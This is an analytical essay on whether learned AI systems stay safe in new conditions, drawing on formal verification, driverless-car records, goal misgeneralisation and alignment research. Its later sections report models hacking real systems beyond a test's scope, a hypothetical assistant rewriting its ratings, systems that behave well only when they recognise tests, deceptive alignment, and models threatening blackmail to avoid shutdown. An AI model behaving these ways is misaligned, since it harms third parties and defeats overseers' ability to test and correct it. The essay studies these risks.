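The main obstacle is deciding what to prove, and faster verifiers would not remove it. To prove that a model recognises every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that is true of exactly those arrays of pixels that show one. It would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and a person whose feet are visible under a parked van, and exclude a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus. Nobody knows how to write such a formula, and if engineers had one, the car could use it instead of the learned model.

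A learned part's training examples serve as its specification, in place of a written one. Any case missing from the examples, such as the unicycle, is therefore missing from the specification too.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Some properties of ordinary software are much easier to specify. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Such work had previously taken years of expert effort. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

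The work started from a set of fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, far too many to test. A proof could cover them all because a crash is defined exactly in terms of the machine's instructions and memory.

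When a language model such as Claude makes mistakes in a proof, they don't endanger the result if a reliable program checks the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small, well-tested checker will reject nonsense and make the model try again. A bad proof wastes only computing time. This is a clear counterexample to the fifth premise, because an unreliable learned model and a reliable checker together produce a result that people can depend on.

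The proofs still cover only the property that somebody wrote down, and they apply to a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. EconoTimes notes that they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. For example, a compression library could pass and still return the wrong data. Claude could prove more where a full written standard existed. It also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method matches its published specification, as the Russian technology site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

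Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects to the phrase "formally verified software" because people verify particular properties of a program and must still trust the definitions and the model of the machine. Keles adds that exact definitions become harder to write as software gets closer to its users, since a screen layout lacks the clear notion of correctness that a database has. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, likewise find in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove.

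Engineers could use the same methods to prove that the car's fallback program always brakes when the measured distance is too short, but they could not prove that the measurement is correct.

### Combining learned models with symbolic methods

Carchidi proposes a different combination, neuro-symbolic AI, which joins learned models with symbolic programs that reason from explicit facts and rules written by people. Carchidi credits symbolic systems with accurate, consistent and auditable results in narrow domains, and learned models with flexibility in broad ones. Neuro-symbolic AI is meant to provide both, and Carchidi wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research on it over five years. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) describes one such design, in which a language model contributes knowledge about the task and a symbolic planner does the rigorous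 search.

Carchidi's main evidence comes from 2024 tests in which researchers at Arizona State University asked models to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the standard problems, but only 23.63 percent of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, solved 100 percent of both. Carchidi concluded that a language model's gains on easy problems don't reliably extend to harder ones of the same type.

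Newer models have made that evidence out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks of eight types, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. They then repeated the test with every meaningful name replaced by a random string, which makes no difference to a symbolic planner.

| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
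|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best symbolic planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The symbolic planners' perfect scores in 2024 depended on the size of the problems. None of the three planners that Corrêa and colleagues tested solved more than 29 of the 45 block-stacking tasks within a limit of 30 minutes per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34. Gemini was much weaker on some other types of task, such as planning for planetary rovers, where it solved 16 and the best symbolic planner solved 34. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, but it lost only seven tasks in total on the four types it never recognised.

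The symbolic planner still has one safety advantage. When it runs out of time it returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a plan that doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every plan from a language model through a validation program and discarded the failures. This simple hybrid system supports Carchidi's recommendation better than the older scores do. It also needs far more hardware than the planners, which ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

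### Rules that meet an open world

A symbolic planner's plan is guaranteed to work only in the world as described to it. In Corrêa and colleagues' delivery example, a truck may drive between any two connected cities. If a flood has closed a road and nobody has updated the description, the planner can still return a plan that fits the description but sends the truck along the flooded road. Carchidi accepts that the performance of symbolic systems "collapses" beyond the knowledge people have given them. Carchidi also quotes critics of a Pentagon computing programme that relied heavily on such systems, who warned in 1984 that AI would "act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". So the first premise is as much a problem for hand-written rules as for learned models.

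A self-driving car that plans with explicit rules still needs a learned model to turn pixels into symbols such as "pedestrian". If the model detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the car will plan for one even though its rules are correct.

Rules can sometimes expose the error, however. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that no pedestrian can sustain 40 kilometres an hour. If the camera model reports a pedestrian and the radar reports that speed, the two readings together contradict the rule, and the car can treat the object as unknown and fast-moving. This works even if the engineer never foresaw electric unicycles, but such rules catch only the novelties that break them.

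Carchidi also considers the proposal to isolate the learned part so that its errors can't spread, and answers with a dilemma: either the system depends on the learned part, in which case that part's errors threaten everything, or it doesn't, and there is little point in having it. But a part can be essential to a system's usefulness without being able to make it unsafe. Claude wrote the software proofs, which few people would have had the time to write, but the checker would have rejected a false one. The dilemma is more serious for a car's perception, because the car depends on it both to get anywhere and to avoid hitting people.

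### An operating domain for a general-purpose assistant

A car company can write down where its cars may drive. There is no obvious equivalent for an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, which people use because they can ask it anything. A ban on medical advice, for example, requires some way to recognise medical questions, usually another learned model. The wording of a request may not reveal its purpose, since someone who asks for 15 times 12 could be doing homework or working out a dose in milligrams for a 12-kilogram child.

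*Science of Safe AI* describes safety as less well defined for chatbots than for robots. It advises designers to assume that users will make errors, try to game the system and use it in unintended ways. The National Academies consider it infeasible to get meaningful guarantees for large general-purpose models by extending existing verification methods.

Engineers have more control over what an assistant can do than over what people ask it. If it may draft emails but not send them, ordinary software can enforce that limit without understanding the emails, and engineers could prove that the software does so. They can also confine the assistant's code to an isolated computer, or require a person's approval for any payment. These limits define an operating domain by the assistant's actions, much as a self-driving car's domain is defined by roads and weather. They make the assistant less useful,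 and they don't protect against harmful answers. If the assistant tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, the parent can give that dose to a child without the software doing anything more.

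## What driverless cars have shown on public roads

Driverless cars combine most of these safeguards. They keep to a stated operating domain, carry several kinds of sensor and get new software when something goes wrong. They also drive among people who behave unexpectedly, so they are the fullest test so far of learned systems in an open world.

### The death in Tempe

During a test in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did after it first detected the woman.

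| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
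| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its category and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the category changed. Each time it reclassified a woman who was walking steadily across the road, it had no record that she had moved. It treated every unknown object as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

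At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was doing 72 kilometres an hour and was 74 metres away. Uber limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction at that point would have left enough room. The software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop within the limits.

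The software then held off braking for one more second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

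The operator looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture was one of the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

People with bicycles are common on roads, so the crash is weak evidence for the first premise. It also complicates the fourth, because the software repeatedly labelled the woman "unknown", roughly as a novelty detector should, but its designers had programmed it to assume that unknown objects stay still. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a crash. The company also left the Volvo's emergency braking on. The crash therefore supports the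 fifth premise only for a system whose makers had removed or weakened its safeguards.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest published record of driving without a human at the wheel. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way. According to Waymo, they were involved in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The rates for crashes with injuries are 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes over the full distance.

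Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police records in the areas where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, exclude freeways, and divide by the miles people drove there. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because the human data include both drivers' miles when two human drivers collide, while Waymo's data include only the Waymo car's miles when it collides with a human driver. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would therefore understate the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

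They then make two adjustments. About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police, so the researchers raise the human rate to include an estimate of these. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. Without the first adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82.

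Waymo has a stake in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. Federal rules require the company to report every crash with an alleged injury, and it publishes a list of the reports it counted. Its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. However, Waymo is the only source for the mileage figures.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate analysis from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that 22 percent were, or might be, serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Waymo's cars without a human driver had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75 percent).

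| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The two analyses reach nearly the same percentage reduction from very different rates. Teoh and colleagues excluded many minor injury claims against Waymo's cars and did not adjust the human figures for unreported crashes. The large reduction therefore doesn't depend on Waymo's adjustments. But the two studies are only partly independent, because Teoh and colleagues also relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote.

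Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes. Almost half of the 64 cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt, which helps explain why the reduction was larger for injuries than for crashes overall.

Teoh and colleagues also caution that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a car "safe". The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could crash less often than average and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver. Some individual crashes also need investigation whatever the average. In January 2026, for example, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry after a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB is also investigating the crash.

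### Failures that affect many cars at once

The same cars have failed in ways few human drivers would. Carchidi described how some of Waymo's cars froze in the street when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025.

A dark traffic light is a fairly ordinary problem for one car, but a power cut can make a whole fleet face it at the same time. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, and a surge in requests can overwhelm the staff even if this safeguard has worked well for years. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. The staff receive 100 requests an hour, and ten people can answer 300. If a power cut makes each car ask three times an hour, the staff receive 3,000 requests in the first hour and leave 2,700 unanswered.

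Road works on freeways have been a more persistent problem. On 18 May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones, and the company accepted restrictions and made corrections. ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reported that Waymo also recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after its cars had entered such zones at least 13 times. But in November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280.

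California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into zones with construction workers and equipment (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo stressed that nobody had crashed or been injured in the Highway 101 incidents (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then suspended freeway driving in all its markets. It had already halted freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

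These incidents are evidence about the "outer loop", in which engineers collect new situations and correct the system. Waymo knew about the problem and had tried to fix it, yet its cars entered another closure six months later. Road works are familiar, but their layout varies between sites, so learning to handle 13 closures does not guarantee that a car will handle a fourteenth correctly.

A regulator can sometimes help cars avoid dangers they fail to perceive. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials notify companies of a temporary zone that their cars must leave or stay out of. This helps only after somebody has identified the danger and drawn the zone.

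### How a low crash rate can coexist with these failures

A crash rate leaves out cars that block a street or enter a building site without hitting anything, so Waymo's figure of 82 percent does not reflect the power cut or the freeway incidents.

An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 gets stuck once every 1,000 days on average, the fleet averages one stuck car a day. If the cars get stuck independently, no more than two will block a street on most days. But if they all run the same software and get stuck only when the power fails, which happens on one day in 1,000, the fleet will run for nearly three years on average without a stuck car, and then all 1,000 will block streets in the same afternoon.

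A shared fault could also injure people. A single fault would have to cause an injury crash in about 22 percent of a fleet of 3,800 cars to offset the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars have avoided. Nothing close to that has happened. But human drivers don't all acquire the same fault overnight, so a regulator has reason to watch for shared faults in a fleet even when its average safety record is excellent.

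### One network or a system of parts

The companies disagree about which design would prevent such failures. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. A composite system divides the work among parts that engineers can test separately, and adds checks on the learned parts' outputs.

Waymo defends the composite approach. It began with many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and has gradually moved to fewer, larger ones. But Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. Thirumalai argues that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car can't undo the consequences. Waymo also keeps detailed maps and combines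 cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It found that its cars could see far better with all three sensors than with fewer.

Tesla is betting on an end-to-end system that uses only cameras. Axios groups it with Wayve and Waabi, which say their networks can reason like humans. If they are right, a car could handle an unfamiliar street without a detailed map or a separate program for each task.

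Mobileye takes a position between these approaches. According to its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), it uses end-to-end models as components of a larger system it calls "Compound AI", which is meant to make the models' behaviour easier to inspect and validate.

Each company's argument suits its business. Waymo has spent more than 15 years on testing and mapping, and safety standards based on its methods would make it harder for newer rivals to catch up. Tesla sells cars to the public and can sell them more cheaply if they need no lidar. Mobileye supplies carmakers with driver-assistance technology, now in more than 230 million vehicles, and wants to sell them its compound design.

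The Tempe crash supports arguments both for and against end-to-end networks. The software lost track of the woman because one part discarded her earlier positions whenever another part changed her label. An end-to-end network need not have such labels, so it could avoid that fault. But the labels allowed investigators to reconstruct the error second by second, and Uber could then correct the rule that caused it. If a single network had made the same mistake, engineers might have had only its input and output to study.

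Waymo's record is good evidence that a composite system can have far fewer crashes than average human drivers on city streets, but it doesn't show that an end-to-end system couldn't do the same. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data. Thirumalai's comparison of the two designs comes from Waymo's own trials, and Axios gives no figures for it.

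### How Mobileye looks for rare failures

Mobileye argues that an average is also the wrong target for training. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. Suppose a fleet encounters one every ten million miles, fails to recognise the rider each time, and causes an injury. Added to Waymo's present record, these crashes would raise its rate from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles. That average would still be 80 percent below the human benchmark, even though the cars failed every time they met this situation.

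Ordinary training has the same weakness, because it minimises average loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to train against the worst kind of situation instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $s$ is a scenario described in words, such as "fallen motorcyclist facing traffic", and $G(s)$ supplies many varied examples of it. The inner part of the formula finds the scenario with the highest average loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that loss. If the model fails on every fallen motorcyclist and on 1 percent of everything else, training works on the fallen motorcyclist first, however rare that scenario is. Training on the individual images with the highest loss would be less useful, because many of them are mislabelled or show a chance lighting effect that will never recur.

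Mobileye searches for such scenarios with a program called Meteor, which uses a model that handles both images and language. Meteor examines the driving model's errors and suggests a common cause. In one case, it suggested that the driving model underrated people whose legs or head were hidden. It then searched millions of hours of recorded driving for related scenes, using queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the driving model does significantly worse on those scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds examples to the training process. When there are too few recordings, another program, Genario, generates video of the same scene in rain, snow or darkness.

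Searching in this way answers part of the objection to relying on more data, but it works best for situations that are already in the recordings and that a model can describe. Meteor could help with electric unicycles, for example, only after a few cars had filmed one and the error had been discovered, because until then it would have no failure to analyse. Mobileye also says it is not trying to catch "black swan" events, meaning combinations of conditions so rare that they are practically unrepeatable.

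Artificial video, like other simulations, can be wrong about how people behave. Neither of Mobileye's two articles reports how much Meteor has reduced failures on the road, so the method is plausible but not yet supported by published results.

### What the record leaves open

Waymo chooses where its cars drive and expands in stages after closed-course trials and phased tests. Its published comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities it covers gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with about 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. They could not adjust for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Waymo also cannot adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

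Avoiding the worst conditions could account for some of the reduction, but probably not most of it. Suppose 1 percent of driving takes place in conditions ten times as dangerous as the rest, and Waymo's cars stay off the road in those conditions while people keep driving. Cars that were only as good as human drivers would then have about 8 percent fewer crashes per mile, far short of the 82 percent reduction. But the record would not show how the cars handle the conditions they avoided, which matter most to the argument about an open world.

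The record also reflects the whole service, not just the learned models. Maps, several sensors, conventional software and remote staff all contribute, and nobody has published what the crash rate would be without any one of them. If remote staff resolve the hardest situations, a low crash rate is evidence against the fifth premise but provides little evidence about the second. The staff may also find it harder to keep up as the fleet grows.

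The result also doesn't automatically extend to other companies. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise suspended its driverless operations that October. It had published too little about its mileage for Teoh and colleagues to determine whether its crash rate was better or worse than a human driver's. Even Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to establish a death rate with much confidence, and their software has changed repeatedly since the first of those miles.

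## Competent systems that pursue the wrong aim in new conditions

The driverless cars failed mostly through lack of skill. Uber's software lost track of a woman walking a bicycle, and Waymo's cars drove into road works. A learned system can also do harm while handling a new situation skilfully, because it learned a different aim in training from the one its designers intended. One example is the car that cuts across the unicycle's path and misses it by a few inches.

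More skill can make this second problem worse. Suppose a system has the wrong aim in 10 percent of new situations and achieves its aim, right or wrong, 20 percent of the time. It then fails at the right aim in 72 percent of new situations and succeeds at a wrong one in 2 percent. If its success rate rises to 95 percent, it fails at the right aim in only 4.5 percent of new situations but succeeds at a wrong one in 9.5 percent.

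### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the original misplaced-coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent started at the left end of a video game level and had to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

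The researchers had specified the reward correctly, since the agent earned points only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" fitted the training levels equally well, just as two rules fitted the even numbers in Marcus's experiment. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues an aim its designers did not intend.

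To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare two explanations of a recorded run $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

One definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two probabilities for a run of the agent. The first is the probability of the run if the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards with prior weights $\eta(R)$. The second is the probability of the run if the agent is a device $d$ that pursues nothing. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and the first probability is higher on average than the second.

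Suppose devices would produce a clean run to the far wall once in 1,000 times, and an agent seeking the wall would produce it half the time. If the wall is one of ten equally likely aims, the probability of the run given an agent is at least 0.05, which is 50 times its probability given a device. The run is also evidence about the agent's aim. If an agent seeking the coin would run past it only once in 1,000 times, the wall is now 500 times as likely as the coin to be the aim. These sums are impractical to compute for a real game, so Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a simple grid world.

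An ordinary test score can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, against 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference could have come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

### A cheap remedy for a known ambiguity

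The remedy required surprisingly little change to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of them, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level and then handled coins placed anywhere. This is good evidence for the scalers, because a little variety of the right kind corrected the aim.

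But the researchers knew which two aims they had to separate. Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show how many ambiguities a simple game can contain:

- A mouse in a maze learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they varied the cheese's position slightly, the mouse still used the corner as a guide, and it stopped doing so only when the region was quite large.
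- An agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem (89 percent of 102 trials). Nothing in its training made either choice correct.
- An agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, it tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

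When an agent learns a substitute for the intended aim, Langosco and colleagues expect the substitute to be easier to learn, for instance because it depends on simpler features or brings more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced ones who care more about food and love. Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce real skill, and a substitute aim that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common, though they don't guarantee that the agent will learn the substitute.

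Novelty detection might not help. An agent that seeks the wall can still choose its actions without difficulty when the coin moves, so the change may not cause it to pause or ask for help.

### Good behaviour while weak or watched

The agent in the coin game cannot gain new powers or hide its aim. Some writers on AI safety worry about a "context disaster", in which a system behaves well while it is weak or under observation and badly later. Developers can test such a system only while they can still correct it, so their tests sample only one set of conditions. Like the photographs from familiar roads, these tests support a statistical guarantee about the same conditions, but not about a system that has become much stronger or that nobody is watching.

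New abilities can change a system's behaviour without changing its aim. Let $U$ measure how well a plan serves the system's aim and $V$ how well it serves people, with $V = 0$ if nobody runs the system at all. Early on, the system can carry out only the plans in a small set $\Pi_1$. Later it has a larger set $\Pi_2$. If it always chooses the plan with the highest $U$, a context disaster means that

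$$V\Big(\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} U(\pi)\Big) > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad V\Big(\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_2} U(\pi)\Big) < 0.$$

A customer service assistant might aim for a high average rating. While it can only write replies, its best plan is to help people, which earns it 4.6 out of 5. If the company then gives it access to the ratings database, it can change every rating to 5 without helping anyone. Even after months of excellent service, the company could not have predicted this from the assistant's replies.

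A system that recognises tests could also behave well only during them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system has a harmful aim, and that such a system would misbehave in 5 percent of tests. After 100 tests without misbehaviour, the chance that the aim is harmful drops to about 0.07 percent. But if a system with a harmful aim recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves well in those, the same 100 tests reduce the chance only to 9.6 percent, and if it recognises every test, the chance stays at 10 percent.

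This argument shows that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new conditions, but disaster doesn't necessarily follow. Behaviour in one set of conditions is often good evidence about behaviour in another. Physicists have no guarantee that electrons will have the same mass next year, but they expect them to. The disagreement is therefore about how much a strong system differs from a weak one. Strong systems have new options and can recognise tests, which are specific reasons to expect them to behave differently.

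*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. Carlsmith's plan begins with getting the system to follow instructions on safe inputs. Developers can practise that step repeatedly, but they can't give a powerful system a chance to seize control just to see what it does.

### Hacking tests that reached real systems

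Some recent incidents involved a change of context from simulation to reality. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking ability in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left it connected to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' skills also worked in the real world, where using them did harm.

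These cases are ambiguous as evidence of a wrong aim, because the models had false information about where they were. A configuration error does not explain a later case, because the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In all these cases, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

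Such incidents seem to be rare. After finding the first four, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly by automatic filtering, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. It found no other case as severe. But Claude was judging Claude models, so it might have overlooked the same problems they did.

### The argument that imitators are safe

The context disaster argument is most convincing for a system that searches for the plan that best serves its aim. An imitation learner instead predicts what a person would do in its situation, and does that. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue from four premises that even a very advanced imitation learner would probably not destroy humanity.

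1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained such control would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.

The conclusion is limited to extinction. People commit fraud and start wars, and a good imitation of them might do the same.

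The fourth premise is the most doubtful in an open world, because a learner can imitate people well in situations like those in its data and badly elsewhere. For example, there is no data on how a person would behave while running as 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed. Cohen and Hutter could reply that a poor imitation is more likely to be clumsy than to carry out a successful takeover, which would require great skill directed at one end. Most of the objections they consider are attempts to explain where that skill and direction could come from.

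Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objects that good prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to. The part of the system that makes those decisions has accuracy as its goal, and it might serve that goal best by first taking control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part needs only a simple model, in which its choices affect a calculation that ends with a prediction. A model in which its choices also affect the outside world is more complicated, and nothing the part has observed supports the addition.

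Yudkowsky also argues that a system able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which would discover the advantages of taking over. But a planner needs someone to supply a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects. If the imitator is predicting how a manager would order computers, its planner might produce a series of emails. According to Cohen and Hutter, the objection does not explain why the system would send them.

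David Krueger suggests that "do this in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so a learner might adopt the first. Cohen and Hutter answer that the rule has to fit all the data, and that even very careful human work, such as agonising for hours over a paper's wording, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure the paper is good.

The objection closest to the context disaster is deceptive alignment, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training might produce an inner agent that has its own goal, imitates people during training so that its parameters stay the same, and pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that such an agent would have to know that it is inside a program on Earth and that its world continues after the next training step, though it needs neither belief to predict well. They also argue that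 some other part of the network must be doing the imitation. During training the agent would only approve that part's output, which something much simpler could do, so training would tend to replace the agent.

The first reply is weaker for language models, because their training text includes descriptions of how developers train and release language models. Cohen and Hutter themselves say the second reply is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's design. The argument becomes more complicated if the agent and the imitating part share parameters.

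Cohen and Hutter discuss a danger they take from Gwern Branwen, that a model might treat its own situation as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continue the story. They answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of their writing would not contain a plan that works. This limits the harm the model could do by following such a story, but it could still attempt something that authors do understand, such as blackmail.

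### Imitation followed by reward

Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement learners and other long-term planners from their conclusion. They consider these dangerous because developers train them to be as competent as possible instead of as human as possible. Today's chatbots fall between imitators and reinforcement learners because developers train them first to predict mostly human text, which is a form of imitation, and then with rewards. Cohen and Hutter do not discuss this combination.

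How much protection the first stage provides depends on the strength of the second. In one common method, developers reward good outputs but penalise the model for departing from the original imitator. If the imitator takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a)$ and the reward is $r(a)$, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take a harmful action that the imitator would choose once in a million times, and let every other action earn zero. If $r/\beta$ is 5 for the harmful action, the trained model chooses it about once in 6,700 times. At 10 it does so about 2 percent of the time, and at 15 about 77 percent. Light training with rewards therefore preserves most of the imitator's restraint, while heavy training can remove it if the reward favours something people rarely do.

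Rewards could also give a model an aim that its developers did not intend. If a grader scores the model's answers in training, and the scores always match what users need, "please the grader" and "help the user" would fit the training equally well, as the coin and the wall did. A model that had learned to please the grader would seem helpful until the two aims called for different answers, for instance when a convincing wrong answer would score better than admitting ignorance.

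### Which alignment training carries over

Developers also use further training, called alignment training, to give models the aims they intend. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether this training's effects extend to new situations. Anthropic had found that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learned from emails that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

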